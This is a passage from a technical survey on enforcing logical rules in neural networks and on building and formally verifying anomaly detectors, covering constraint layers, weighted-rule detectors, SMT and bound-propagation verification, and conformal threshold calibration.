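The DL2 penalty barely increased rule satisfaction, while MultiplexNet raised it to 100% with class accuracy only 0.6 percentage points below the plain network's. However, a network can satisfy this rule and still be wrong. MultiplexNet put 14.6% of the images in the wrong group, and the rule forced it to give a group a very high probability in those cases too. When an image is ambiguous, a network that satisfies the rule cannot reflect that uncertainty in its group probabilities.

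### The cost of DNF

The rule for CIFAR-100 is adapted from the work on DL2, where it required each of the 20 groups to be either very likely or very unlikely. Multiplying this out gives 2²⁰ alternatives, more than a million, and MultiplexNet would need a branch for each. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one very likely group makes all the others unlikely, and Hoernle and colleagues used this to reduce the number of alternatives to 20.

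Most rules have no such shortcut. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) reports that MultiplexNet struggles to scale to complicated constraints for this reason. In *DisjunctiveNet*, Pal and Li (2026) measured the growth in their own layer, which also expands rules into DNF. When they increased the number of rules from six to ten, with two alternatives per rule, the number of variables in the layer's optimisation problem rose from 454 to 7,174 and the time per prediction from 0.02 to 0.92 seconds.

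The growth can be slower in practice because many combinations contradict themselves and can be dropped. In Pal and Li's simulated cooling system, at most five rules applied to any one input, and the largest problem had 233 variables.

A different normal form would not remove the difficulty altogether. A layer that always produces a valid output must solve the satisfiability problem when the logical rules are arbitrary, and that problem is NP-hard. Later methods can therefore be fast on rules with a favourable structure, but probably not on all rules.

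### Fixing one variable at a time

Some constraint layers avoid branches and correct the outputs in a fixed order. *PiShield* (2024) provides a package for the machine-learning library PyTorch, with layers that guarantee the outputs meet a set of requirements for any input. Developers can use the layers during training or add them afterwards. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a first constraint layer for models that generate tables of data. That layer, from 2024, handled only linear inequalities joined by "and".

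In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) extended that layer to rules with "or". Their Disjunctive Refinement Layer also solves the problem of dependent variables. Before training, it eliminates the variables one by one, starting with the last, and derives the conditions that the earlier variables must satisfy. For example, it eliminates x from y + 2 ≤ x and x ≤ 5 to obtain y + 2 ≤ 5. When the network makes a prediction, the layer goes through the variables in order and moves each one to the nearest value allowed by the rules and the variables already fixed. If the rules contain "or", the allowed values may form separate intervals. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the output satisfies the rules whenever they have a solution, whatever the order of the variables.

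The order still affects the result. Suppose the raw outputs are x = 3 and y = 4. If y comes first, the layer lowers it to 3 and then raises x to 5. If x comes first, it stays at 3 and y drops to 1. The closest valid point by straight-line distance is x = 4.5, y = 2.5, which neither order produces. Users should therefore put the variables they most want to preserve first.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on five generative models and five datasets. Without it, in 13 of the 25 model-dataset combinations, more than half of the generated rows broke at least one rule. In the five combinations that used the house-price dataset, every row broke a rule. One rule for that dataset required any house in either of two postcodes to cost more than $400,000. With the layer, no row in any combination broke a rule.

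The layer also made the generated data more useful. Classifiers trained on this data and tested on real data had higher F1 scores in 19 of 20 comparisons. Discarding invalid rows instead lowered the score in 17 of 20, and for house prices it had produced no dataset after 24 hours. Generating 1,000 rows took at most 0.22 seconds with the layer and at most 0.15 seconds without it. The main drawback is that the number of derived conditions can grow exponentially when variables are eliminated during the preparation stage.

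### Moving to the nearest valid output

Other methods use projection, which replaces an invalid output with the nearest valid one and leaves valid outputs unchanged. MultiplexNet changes valid outputs too. For example, if the output must lie between 0 and 1, it turns a raw output of 0.9 into about 0.60. Adding it to a trained network would therefore require further training.

Projection is easiest when the valid outputs form a convex set, which contains every point on the line between any two of its members. *HardNet* (2024) keeps outputs within such sets throughout training. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of linear constraints that vary with the input, and lets training adjust how the layer corrects an output. Zhao, Lee and colleagues also prove that the constrained networks can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints. *HardNet++* (Goertzen,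 Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints by correcting the output repeatedly. Under certain conditions, this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance, but a small violation can remain.

Rules with "or" usually do not give a convex set. If y must be at most 3 or at least 7, then 3 and 7 are valid but 5 is not. Pal and Li's DisjunctiveNet handles such rules by adding a variable η for the distance between the raw output and the corrected one, which the layer minimizes. For a raw output of 4.5, the nearest valid point is 3 under the first alternative, at distance 1.5, and 7 under the second, at distance 2.5. The layer fills in the space between the two alternatives, so it also includes mixtures of these points, but every mixture has η above 1.5, so the minimum is at the valid point 3.

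This can fail when there is a tie. For a raw output of 5, both 3 and 7 are at distance 2. Their midpoint in the filled-in space is also at distance 2, but it sets y to the forbidden value 5. The guarantee therefore requires a solver that returns an optimal point at a corner of the space, as the common simplex method does.

Pal and Li's rules can depend on the input, whereas they describe MultiplexNet as limited to rules that are the same for every input. On the simulated cooling system, DisjunctiveNet satisfied all rules, even in hotter and busier conditions than it was trained on. A version that needs less computation fills in the space for each rule separately and grows only linearly with the number of rules, but it broke some of them. Each prediction took about 29 milliseconds, compared with less than a microsecond for the plain network.

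The results were less clear when the researchers used marker genes to classify cells. They report that predictions always satisfy the rules for cells whose rules do not conflict, but their detailed tables show satisfaction rates of only 88 to 95%. When rules do conflict, the layer returns the network's raw output. The rules helped most when there was little training data. With 12 training cells, the average F1 score across cell types was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the plain network. With several hundred cells, the plain network scored higher.

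*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) also chooses one alternative, but combines this with projection. A second network estimates how far the raw output is from each convex piece of the valid set, and the layer projects the output onto the nonempty piece with the smallest estimate. This avoids the failure at y = 4 as long as at least one piece is nonempty. The guarantee holds however badly the second network is trained, because a bad estimate only moves the output further than necessary. MultiplexNet, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer and DisjunctiveNet all trained under hard constraints of this kind earlier, although Chung and Kousik call ShardNet the first architecture to do so.

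### Labels and other discrete outputs

Semantic probabilistic layers, introduced in 2022, set the probability of every forbidden combination of labels to zero and rescale the rest. In the shark example, the layer removes the 0.08 for a shark that is not a fish and divides the other probabilities by 0.92. A shark that is also a fish then has probability 0.72/0.92, or about 0.78. The probabilistic algebraic layer from 2025 extends this approach to rules that also involve real numbers. Both layers have to compute the total probability of all valid outputs, which can take a very long time for large problems.

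*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, November 2026) avoids computing this total. Like the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, it derives hidden conditions in advance. It then goes through the variables in order and gives each one the most probable value that is still allowed. Suppose an object must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.395, which is just enough to make yellow the most likely.

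The preparation time grows exponentially with the "conflict width", roughly the largest number of earlier variables that directly or indirectly restrict a single variable. A large set of rules is therefore manageable if each variable depends on only a few others.

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the game *Warcraft II*, where a network had to find the path with the lowest total weight between opposite corners of a grid. The table gives the percentage of paths that were valid and the percentage that also had the lowest weight. CCN+ is an earlier layer that also guarantees that outputs satisfy its rules.

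| Method | 12 × 12 grid: valid / cheapest | 30 × 30 grid: valid / cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 / 59.7 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 / 74.2 | timed out |
| CASPER | 100 / 78.7 | 100 / 12.1 |
| CASPER, added only after training | 100 / 78.3 | 100 / 11.5 |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5 / 57.8 | 9.4 / 5.7 |

Adding the CASPER layer to an already trained network worked almost as well as training with it. When the layer was removed after training, the network did little better than one trained without it, and slightly worse on the small grid. The network had apparently not learned the rules, so the guarantee holds only with the layer in place.

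On the large grid, every path was valid, but only about one in eight had the lowest total weight. This may be partly because fixing variables in order can lead to a poor overall choice. Suppose a network gives "shark" a probability of 0.6 and "fish" a probability of 0.05. If "shark" comes first, the layer accepts it and then has to accept "fish" as well. If the two are independent, that combination has a probability of only 0.03, while rejecting both, which is also valid, has a probability of 0.38.

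## Putting rules into a deep anomaly detector

The layers in the previous section constrain networks that output the answer directly, such as a label or a flow rate. *DeepSaDe* (2023) presents a way to train such networks so that rules of the form "whenever the input satisfies A, the output must satisfy B" are guaranteed to hold for every possible input. An anomaly detector is harder to constrain because its decision comes from comparing a score with a threshold, not directly from the network.

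Deep SVDD, a common deep anomaly detector, trains a network to map normal inputs to points near a fixed centre and uses the squared distance from the centre as the anomaly score (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025, *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*). The coordinates of these points have no meaning that an expert could write a rule about, so the rule would have to concern the detector's verdict, which also depends on the score formula and the threshold.

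Training data are also less useful for checking rules in an anomaly detector than in a supervised classifier, where a wrong rule usually conflicts with some labels and lowers accuracy. A detector's training data contain few or no anomalies, so they can't show whether a rule about anomalies is right or whether the detector has learned to apply it. Deep SVDD can even reach a perfect training loss by mapping every input to the centre, which gives normal and abnormal inputs the same score. Abu Zaid and colleagues do not enforce any rules, but they prove that one class of invertible networks avoids this collapse, because the networks' usual training objective equals that of Deep SVDD plus a term that penalises shrinking the data to a point.

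Autoencoders are easier to constrain because they output a copy of the input, so a rule about the data is also a rule about the output. The pump rule, for example, allows either a stopped pump with no flow or a running pump with a flow between 2 and 5. If the last layer enforces this rule, the network cannot exactly reproduce an input that breaks it. For a stopped pump with a flow of 3, the nearest valid output is a running pump with the same flow, so the squared error is at least 1 whatever the weights. Any threshold below 1 guarantees an alarm for this input. The guarantee is weak for small violations. A running pump with a flow of 5.1 is 0.1 from a valid output, so its squared error could be as low as 0.01.

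### A plan for rules that link inputs and outputs

In October 2024, Katzke and colleagues proposed extending MultiplexNet, which enforces rules on outputs, to rules that link a detector's outputs to its inputs. Their four-page paper is a research plan without results. They intended to start with a survey in which people accepted or rejected recommendations to grant benefits to unemployed job-seekers. The synthetic job-seeker profiles listed features such as work experience, communication skills and county of origin, and the recommendations were deliberately biased on some of these features. An anomaly was an unexpected reaction to a recommendation.

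Katzke and colleagues meant the rules as a sanity check, so that the detector would treat some basic rationality from the participants as normal, such as accepting benefits for strong candidates. They planned to move on to a larger version of the survey, data from chemical processes and more elaborate rules.

They do not describe how the extended layer would work. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", which gives the layer two branches. MultiplexNet would learn which one to use, but A concerns the input, which the network cannot change. When A is true, only the branch for B can satisfy the rule, so the layer would presumably have to test the input first and rule out every branch whose input conditions are false. Pal and Li's DisjunctiveNet already handles input-dependent rules in supervised networks, so the extension looks feasible.

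### What such a rule would guarantee

Suppose each skill is rated from 0 to 10 and the system has recommended a benefit. If the candidate's mean skill is at least 8, the layer forces the predicted probability of acceptance to be at least 0.7. The score is the gap between this prediction and the participant's reaction, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The detector flags scores above 0.5.

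If someone rejects the recommendation for a candidate with a mean skill of 8 or more, the score equals the predicted probability, which is at least 0.7, so the detector always flags the rejection, whatever the network has learned. The table shows how this changes with the candidate and the threshold.

| Mean skill | Predicted acceptance | Reaction | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
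| 8.0 | 0.84 | rejects | 0.84 | flagged | flagged |
| 8.5 | 0.75 | rejects | 0.75 | flagged | not flagged |
| 8.5 | 0.75 | accepts | 0.25 | not flagged | not flagged |
| 7.9 | 0.38 | rejects | 0.38 | not flagged | not flagged |

At a mean skill of 7.9 the rule does not apply, and the network can predict anything. The top and bottom rows could come from the same raw output. With MultiplexNet's interval formula, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.84 if the allowed range is 0.7 to 1, and 0.38 if it is 0 to 1. A small error in recording one skill can therefore change whether the guarantee covers a candidate.

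Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the guarantee, even though the layer still enforces its rule. The detector can then miss any rejection for which the network predicts a value between 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold could easily end up that high, because engineers often choose or adjust it after training to reduce false alarms. Whoever sets it needs to know that it must stay below 0.7.

The rule also limits false alarms. It caps the score of an accepted strong candidate at 0.3, so the detector never flags one at a threshold of 0.5. For strong candidates, the detector therefore gives the same verdicts as one line of ordinary code that flags every rejection and nothing else. Building the rule into the network is worthwhile only if it improves the detector elsewhere. Katzke and colleagues hope that constraints will improve performance and reduce the data needed, but they have not tested this for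 anomaly detection.

### What the authors have done since

No results from the survey experiment seem to have appeared by December 2026. Katzke's (2025) talk *Towards Trustworthy Graph Anomaly Detection via Logical Constraints* presented early work on a related idea for graphs, in which the anomalies are unusual nodes. The method first learns formulas that describe how normal nodes behave, as a stand-in for rules from experts. Katzke still planned to build these formulas into a neural network, and expected guarantees only where the constraints apply. *Simon Lutz*, a profile on the website of the authors' research centre, RC Trust, describes networks that are "safe by construction" as one of Lutz's aims, but lists no later paper on rules in anomaly detectors.

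Katzke and Müller have also worked on learning readable rules instead of imposing them. Hossain, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection*, introduced SYRAN, which searches for equations f(x) ≈ 1 that hold for all normal data. The further f(x) is from 1, the more anomalous the input. To avoid useless equations such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, which are true of every input, the search penalises functions that also stay close to 1 on random points. It penalises long equations as well.

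When SYRAN was given the orbital periods T and distances a of 13 planets and dwarf planets, about 30% of the equations it found were versions of Kepler's third law, T²/a³ = 1 in suitable units. On a dataset of Italian wines, one equation, 1.0759/(x − 11.1282), where x is the alcohol content, separated the normal type from the others perfectly. It equals 1 when x is about 12.2.

Across 19 datasets, the average of 50 equations performed about as well as established detectors, with no statistically significant difference from the best of them. The best single equation for each dataset did better, but Hossain and colleagues used the test labels to pick it. They argue that an expert could choose well by reading the equations, but did not test this. SYRAN's equations describe exactly how the detector computes its score, but they do not guarantee that it will flag any particular kind of anomaly,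 because nobody imposed a rule on it.

Neider's later work on anomaly detectors has focused mainly on verification, which checks networks after training. RC Trust's *checking the ai that checks chemical processes* (2026) reports that his project has received almost 500,000 euros for a second phase.

### Checking the rules beside the detector

A developer who only wants a guarantee that the system flags rule violations can leave the detector unchanged and check the rules separately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, by Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, does this for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. Their system, LogicOOD, uses separate networks to recognise concepts in an image, such as the type, colour and shape of a German traffic sign. A rule might be that every stop sign is a red octagon. The rules allow 43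 of the 1,720 possible combinations, one for each type of sign.

If the recognised concepts break a rule, LogicOOD sets the outlier score equal to the threshold, which is enough to flag the image. Otherwise, it combines the ordinary outlier scores of the concept networks. Unlike in the job-seeker example, moving the threshold does not weaken the guarantee, because the score for a violation moves with it. Adding a rule never causes the system to accept an image that the existing rules rejected.

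As with any learned grounding, the guarantee covers only what the networks recognise, so a blue octagon mistaken for a red one can pass as a stop sign. Mistaking a real stop sign's red for blue causes a false alarm. In an experiment with 16 classes of primates, the class network misclassified 46.8% of the normal images that LogicOOD rejected, compared with 18.6% of all normal images.

The standard measure in these experiments is AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50%. Adding the rules lowered AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2% on the primates, but raised it slightly, from 99.77% to 99.85%, on traffic signs, where the concept networks were more accurate. Kirchheim and colleagues point out that adding more concepts and rules tends to make the system reject more normal inputs. They think this makes the system less usable but not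 less safe.

That is reasonable if false alarms do little harm. In a chemical plant they can stop production, and operators may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

The rules alone had an AUROC of about 86% on traffic signs. If nearly all normal signs passed the check, the rules caught roughly three quarters of the outliers, and the ordinary scores had to catch the rest.

### Rules with weights

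Many rules have exceptions, so a strict check flags harmless inputs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) therefore gives each rule a weight learned from normal data. A Markov logic network is a set of weighted rules that defines a probability for every combination of concepts. The outlier score is the negative of the total weight of the satisfied rules. The rule that stop signs are octagons had a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the score by that amount. An operator can therefore see how much each broken rule added to the score.

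Kirchheim and Ortmeier multiply this score by p, the share of normal images that an existing detector rates at least as unusual as the new one. This share is near 1 for a typical image and near 0 for a very unusual one.

The product does not guarantee that a given violation will raise an alarm. If the weights add up to 100, an image that breaks the octagon rule but otherwise looks entirely typical (p = 1) scores −95.1, while an image that obeys every rule but looks slightly less typical (p = 0.9) scores −90. Higher scores are more anomalous, so any threshold that flags the first image also flags the second.

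In return, the weights can make imperfect rules useful. The table shows AUROC for an ensemble of concept networks without rules, with strict rules and with weighted rules.

| Dataset | No rules | Strict rules | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.80% | 99.85% | 99.89% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 83.4% | 54.5% | 90.4% |

An automatic search through 702 candidates selected five rules for faces, and these rules show why strict enforcement failed. One was that every person is young, so a strict check rejects every older face. Another was that anyone with heavy makeup has grey hair. Weights can be negative, in which case breaking a rule makes an image look more normal. Someone who reads the rules without their weights could therefore conclude the opposite of what the detector does. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also warn that a learned rule such as "anyone who is not male has no beard" could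 disadvantage people who are rare in the training data.

Both approaches work best when the concept networks make different mistakes. On traffic signs, Kirchheim and Ortmeier tried a version in which the networks for type, colour and shape shared most of their parameters. AUROC fell from 86% to 48% for the strict rules alone, and from 86% to 54% for the weighted rules. Shared parameters can make the networks' errors consistent with one another. A strange image misclassified as a stop sign may then also be classified as red and octagonal, so it breaks no rule.

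### Sparing rare but permitted traces

The methods so far use rules to raise alarms, whereas Gaikwad and colleagues want to use them to prevent false alarms on traces that are rare but follow the rules. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the traces in an event log, then extract DECLARE rules from the log. An expert selects rules that are rarely triggered but almost always satisfied when they are. In a log about writing research papers, one such rule is that developing a method must eventually be followed by a final decision.

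For each position in a rebuilt trace, the autoencoder gives a probability for every activity. Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for training neural networks with fuzzy logic, use these probabilities as truth values and compute how well the trace satisfies a rule. To combine truth values x₁, …, xₙ with "for all", they use

1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where a larger p gives more weight to the worst violations. With p = 2, if 99 traces satisfy the rule completely and one breaks it completely, the result is still 0.9. Fine-tuning rewards the autoencoder for satisfying the rule on traces that obey it and for breaking the rule on traces that violate it.

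After fine-tuning, the detector uses only the reconstruction error and a threshold. It does not check the rule again, so it may miss a violation or flag a permitted trace.

Gaikwad and colleagues tested the method on eight synthetic logs and three real ones, after inserting anomalies into 30% of the cases. The table shows F1 scores without and with rules for some of the logs, with 10 or 300 rare but permitted traces in the training data.

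| Log | 10 rare traces | 300 rare traces |
|---|---|---|
| Paper (synthetic) | 0.38 → 0.58 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| P2P (synthetic) | 0.39 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Large (synthetic) | 0.27 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.64 |
| Wide (synthetic) | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| BPIC12 (real) | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| BPIC13 (real) | 0.27 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| BPIC17 (real) | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.51 |

The scores improved on nine of the eleven logs, fell on Wide, and barely changed on BPIC17. Gaikwad and colleagues think these two logs were too complex for the autoencoder.

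On the synthetic logs, the gains came from detecting more of the anomalies. The share of alarms that were genuine fell slightly, so the number of false alarms must have risen, although the aim was to reduce it. A different threshold might have turned the gains into fewer false alarms instead, but the published results don't show this.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. The baseline was trained on the rare traces together with all the others, while the new method was fine-tuned on them separately. Fine-tuning on the rare traces without any rule might have helped too. The choice of rule did matter, since the gains varied widely among the seven types tested. But with one type, "succession", the F1 score on the Paper log rose slightly even though the autoencoder had largely failed to learn the rule.

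### Learning to recognise violations that never occur

If normal data never break a rule, a network trained to evaluate the rule can get every training example right by always answering "satisfied". *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by creating artificial violations, a method it calls chimera training. One of its rules for videos is that if there is a baby, it must be in front of an adult who is watching it. To create a violation, the method can combine the network's internal features for a video with a baby and its features for another video in which no adult is watching a baby. The labels of the two videos determine that the correct answer is "violated".

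The method breaks each rule into its logical parts and trains a small network for each part, starting with the simplest. It does not generate images or videos. In use, all the features come from a single image or video. Training requires labels for the concepts in the rules, but no anomalies.

The table compares AUROC for four ways of evaluating the rules. The baseline estimates the probability of each concept and combines these probabilities as if the concepts were independent. For "if A then B", it multiplies the probability of A by the probability that B is false.

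| Dataset | Rules | Independent concepts | Normal examples only | Chimeras, one network per rule | Chimeras, one network per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, simulated videos | 26 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| OpenImages, photographs | 16 | 82.1% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| VidOR, real videos | 35 | 49.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 72.4% |

Training on normal examples alone did no better than guessing. Chimeras improved on the baseline for all three datasets, and most of the gain remained when a single network evaluated the whole rule. Ascárate and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement mainly to the artificial violations. Splitting the rule into parts makes it easier to see which part the network marks as violated.

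Chimera training is most useful when concepts are hard to recognise or depend on each other. On simple still images of coloured shapes, the baseline already reached 99.95%. On VidOR, the concept network had an average precision of only 5.7%. Combining its probabilities was useless, but the chimera-trained networks could still extract some information from its features.

Ascárate and colleagues say they do not prove that their networks follow the logic for every input. An image can therefore break a rule and still get a low anomaly score, even if the concept network recognises every concept in it correctly.

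## Checking an anomaly detector after training

Engineers who trained a detector without any rules can still get a guarantee by checking it afterwards. They can prove a property of its output for every input in a region, for example that no small change to a known fault will make the detector miss it. Or they can use held-out data to limit how often the detector is wrong, for example to a false alarm rate of 1%.

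### Proving a bound on the reconstruction error

Böing, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, used an SMT solver to find the largest reconstruction error an autoencoder can make in a given region. An SMT solver determines whether a formula that combines logic with arithmetic has a solution. Their formula joins three parts with "and":

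- The network, with an equation for each neuron. Many neurons compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with 0, which the formula expresses as "if … then … else".
- The region, as linear inequalities that keep each input within a range.
- The error, as the condition that at least one output differs from its input by more than ε.

If the formula has a solution, the solver returns an input in the region whose error exceeds ε. Otherwise, the solver proves that no such input exists. A binary search over ε then finds the largest error in the region to any chosen accuracy.

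The smallest example has two inputs, x and y, both between −1 and 1. Its one hidden neuron computes h = max(0, x − y), and the outputs are 2h and −2h. The network reconstructs the input (1, −1) as (4, −4), an error of 3, and the solver would find no input with a larger error. With a threshold of 3 or more, the detector therefore never raises an alarm in this region.

Proving that small changes cannot hide an anomaly requires the opposite error condition. The solver searches near the anomaly for an input on which every output's error is within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the anomaly is (1, −1). If each input value can change by at most 0.3, no such input exists, so the detector always raises an alarm. If each value can change by up to 0.4, the solver can return (0.6, −0.6), which the network rebuilds as (2.4, −2.4). The error on each output is 1.8, so this change hides the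 anomaly. The exact limit on the change to each value is one third.

The researchers tested an autoencoder with 35 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 35 outputs on artificial waves and heart recordings. In all 12 regions, random sampling underestimated the largest error, giving a value 13 to 40% below the one found by their general-purpose solver. The solver was too slow for standard image datasets, and it needs an error measure that linear arithmetic can express, which excludes the usual squared error.

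### Verifying an ensemble one member at a time

The time a solver needs to verify a network can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection* (Böing, Klüttermann and Müller, 2022) therefore verifies many small networks instead of one large one. Its detector, DEAN, is an ensemble in which each member uses a random selection of the features and is trained to output 1 for normal data. The anomaly score is the root mean square of the members' deviations from their own average outputs on the training data.

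For a normal input and a small box around it, the solver finds each member's largest possible deviation wᵢ. With m members, no input in the box can score higher than

√((w₁² + … + w_m²)/m).

If this bound is below the threshold, the detector raises no alarm anywhere in the box. Otherwise, the method removes the members with the largest wᵢ until the bound falls below the threshold. For example, three members with deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give a bound of 0.24. If the threshold is 0.15, removing the third member lowers the bound to 0.1 and completes the proof.

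The bound may be too high, because different members can reach their largest deviations on different inputs. To check this, the researchers combined the members' worst inputs into one by majority vote on each feature and compared its score with the bound. The gap was below 2% on all 20 images of handwritten digits. The ensemble had 1,000 members that each used 32 pixels. Making it robust around one image reduced it to 856 members and barely changed its AUROC.

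*Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Böing, 2023) gives more detail on tests with eight other datasets, which had 10 to 561 features. The tests used ten ensembles of 100 members for each dataset and 20 inputs to make robust. Making an input robust required removing fewer than 10% of the members on average, and at most 22% for 90% of inputs. A few inputs would have required removing more than half the ensemble.

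An ensemble of autoencoders did much worse. Its bounds, relative to its threshold, were more than 100 times as high as DEAN's, and the solver timed out on the dataset with 561 features. The comparison probably exaggerates how fragile autoencoders are, because the solver bounds the largest error in any one feature. Converting this bound to the autoencoders' usual error measure multiplies it by the square root of the number of features, which is about 11 for 128 features.

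The Dortmund proofs show only that normal inputs remain classified as normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy them too. Removing the most sensitive members may also lower the scores of real anomalies. AUROC might not reveal this, because it depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, not on whether anomalies still exceed the threshold.

### Larger networks and faster bounds

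Faster verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's outputs from bounds on its inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the formulas for the simplest version, interval bound propagation. If a layer's inputs lie between l and u, its weighted sums lie between

W₊l + W₋u and W₊u + W₋l,

where W₊ contains the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones.

In the two-input example, x − y lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2 and the first output between 0 and 4. Comparing this range with the range of x gives a maximum error of 5, although the true maximum is 3. The bound is loose because the calculation treats h and x as independent. Dividing the region into four equal squares lowers the bound to 4, and further divisions bring it closer to 3.

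*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier that splits the problem into pieces and uses tighter linear bounds. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before reaching a result, the user gets neither a proof nor a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN has won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year since 2021. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, second place went to a tool that researchers built with Claude Code in two months. The table compares the 2020 autoencoder with some of the networks in the 2026 competition.

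| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder from 2020 | about 400 | 35 |
| Detectors of distribution shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove every property. At least half of the teams voted to include the shift detectors and the CIFAR-100 classifiers in the main track, which suggests that verification is at least sometimes feasible at those sizes. The difficulty also depends on how many input values can change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists properties for VGG16 that allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

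*ALMA* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) still describes the robustness of autoencoders as relatively underexplored compared with that of classifiers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train variational autoencoders that limits their worst-case error under small input changes.

Verifiers can also be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) found bugs in three well-established ones, including α,β-CROWN. Even a correct algorithm may assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested one of α,β-CROWN's algorithms, which ignores rounding errors, on networks that contained backdoors. The algorithm wrongly reported 97% of images as safe.

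### Guarantees without a search

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can change the output. If an anomaly has score s, the threshold is τ and the score's Lipschitz constant is L, no input change smaller than (s − τ)/L can lower the score to the threshold. In the two-input example, s is 3, τ is 2 and L is 3, so the limit is one third, the same as the solver's.

Usually only an upper bound on L is known. In the example, the outputs change by at most four times as much as the inputs. The error is the difference between input and output, so it changes by at most five times as much as the input, and the guarantee covers only input changes below 0.2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is a tutorial on networks designed to have a known bound. The guarantee for such a network can be computed in a single forward pass, but engineers have to plan for this before training.

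Randomised smoothing takes an existing detector, runs it on many copies of an input with random noise added, and returns the most common verdict. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can reverse that verdict. This guarantee covers the smoothed detector, not the original, and holds only with high probability because the method estimates the majority from samples. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applied smoothing to a detector of product defects and found that too much noise can hide the defects. The size of the changes covered by the guarantee also depended heavily on the threshold.

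### Calibrating the threshold on normal data

A proof about a region does not show how often the detector will be wrong in use. Conformal prediction, which the first section introduced for sets of labels, can also set a detector's threshold to limit false alarms. It needs only anomaly scores, so it works with any detector.

Suppose engineers have 999 normal records that they did not use for training and want at most 1% false alarms. They use the 990th smallest of these records' scores as the threshold. The detector flags every new record with a higher score.

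This works because, if a new normal record and the other 999 are exchangeable, the new record's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags the record only if its rank is between 991 and 1,000, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

For n records and a target of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and the probability of a false alarm is

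(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With fewer than 99 records and a 1% target, k is larger than n, so the detector could never raise an alarm. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit of ⌊α(n+1)⌋/(n+1) on the false-alarm rate when scores have no ties. With 150 records, that limit is 0.66%, so rounding puts the rate at most 0.34 percentage points below the target.

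Calibrating a detector on normal data does not limit how many anomalies it misses. A detector that gave every record a random score could be calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate, and it would miss 99% of anomalies.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. About 46% of possible sets of 999 records would give a threshold whose long-run false-alarm rate is above 1%. Engineers who calibrate once and then use the detector for years may prefer a PAC guarantee, the type of bound used earlier for extracted formulas. If they set the threshold at the 995th smallest score instead, the probability that the long-run rate exceeds 1% falls to about 3%.

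### Limiting missed anomalies as well

*PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) provides PAC guarantees for both false alarms and missed anomalies. It sets one threshold high enough to limit false alarms on normal records and a second low enough to limit misses on labelled anomalies. If the second is at least as high as the first, any threshold between them satisfies both guarantees.

This takes at least 59 labelled anomalies for a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

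If the scores of normal and abnormal records overlap too much, no threshold keeps both error rates within their limits, so PAC-Wrap relaxes the limits step by step. The researchers tested PAC-Wrap with DevNet, a detector that learns from a few labelled anomalies, and initially set both limits at 5%.

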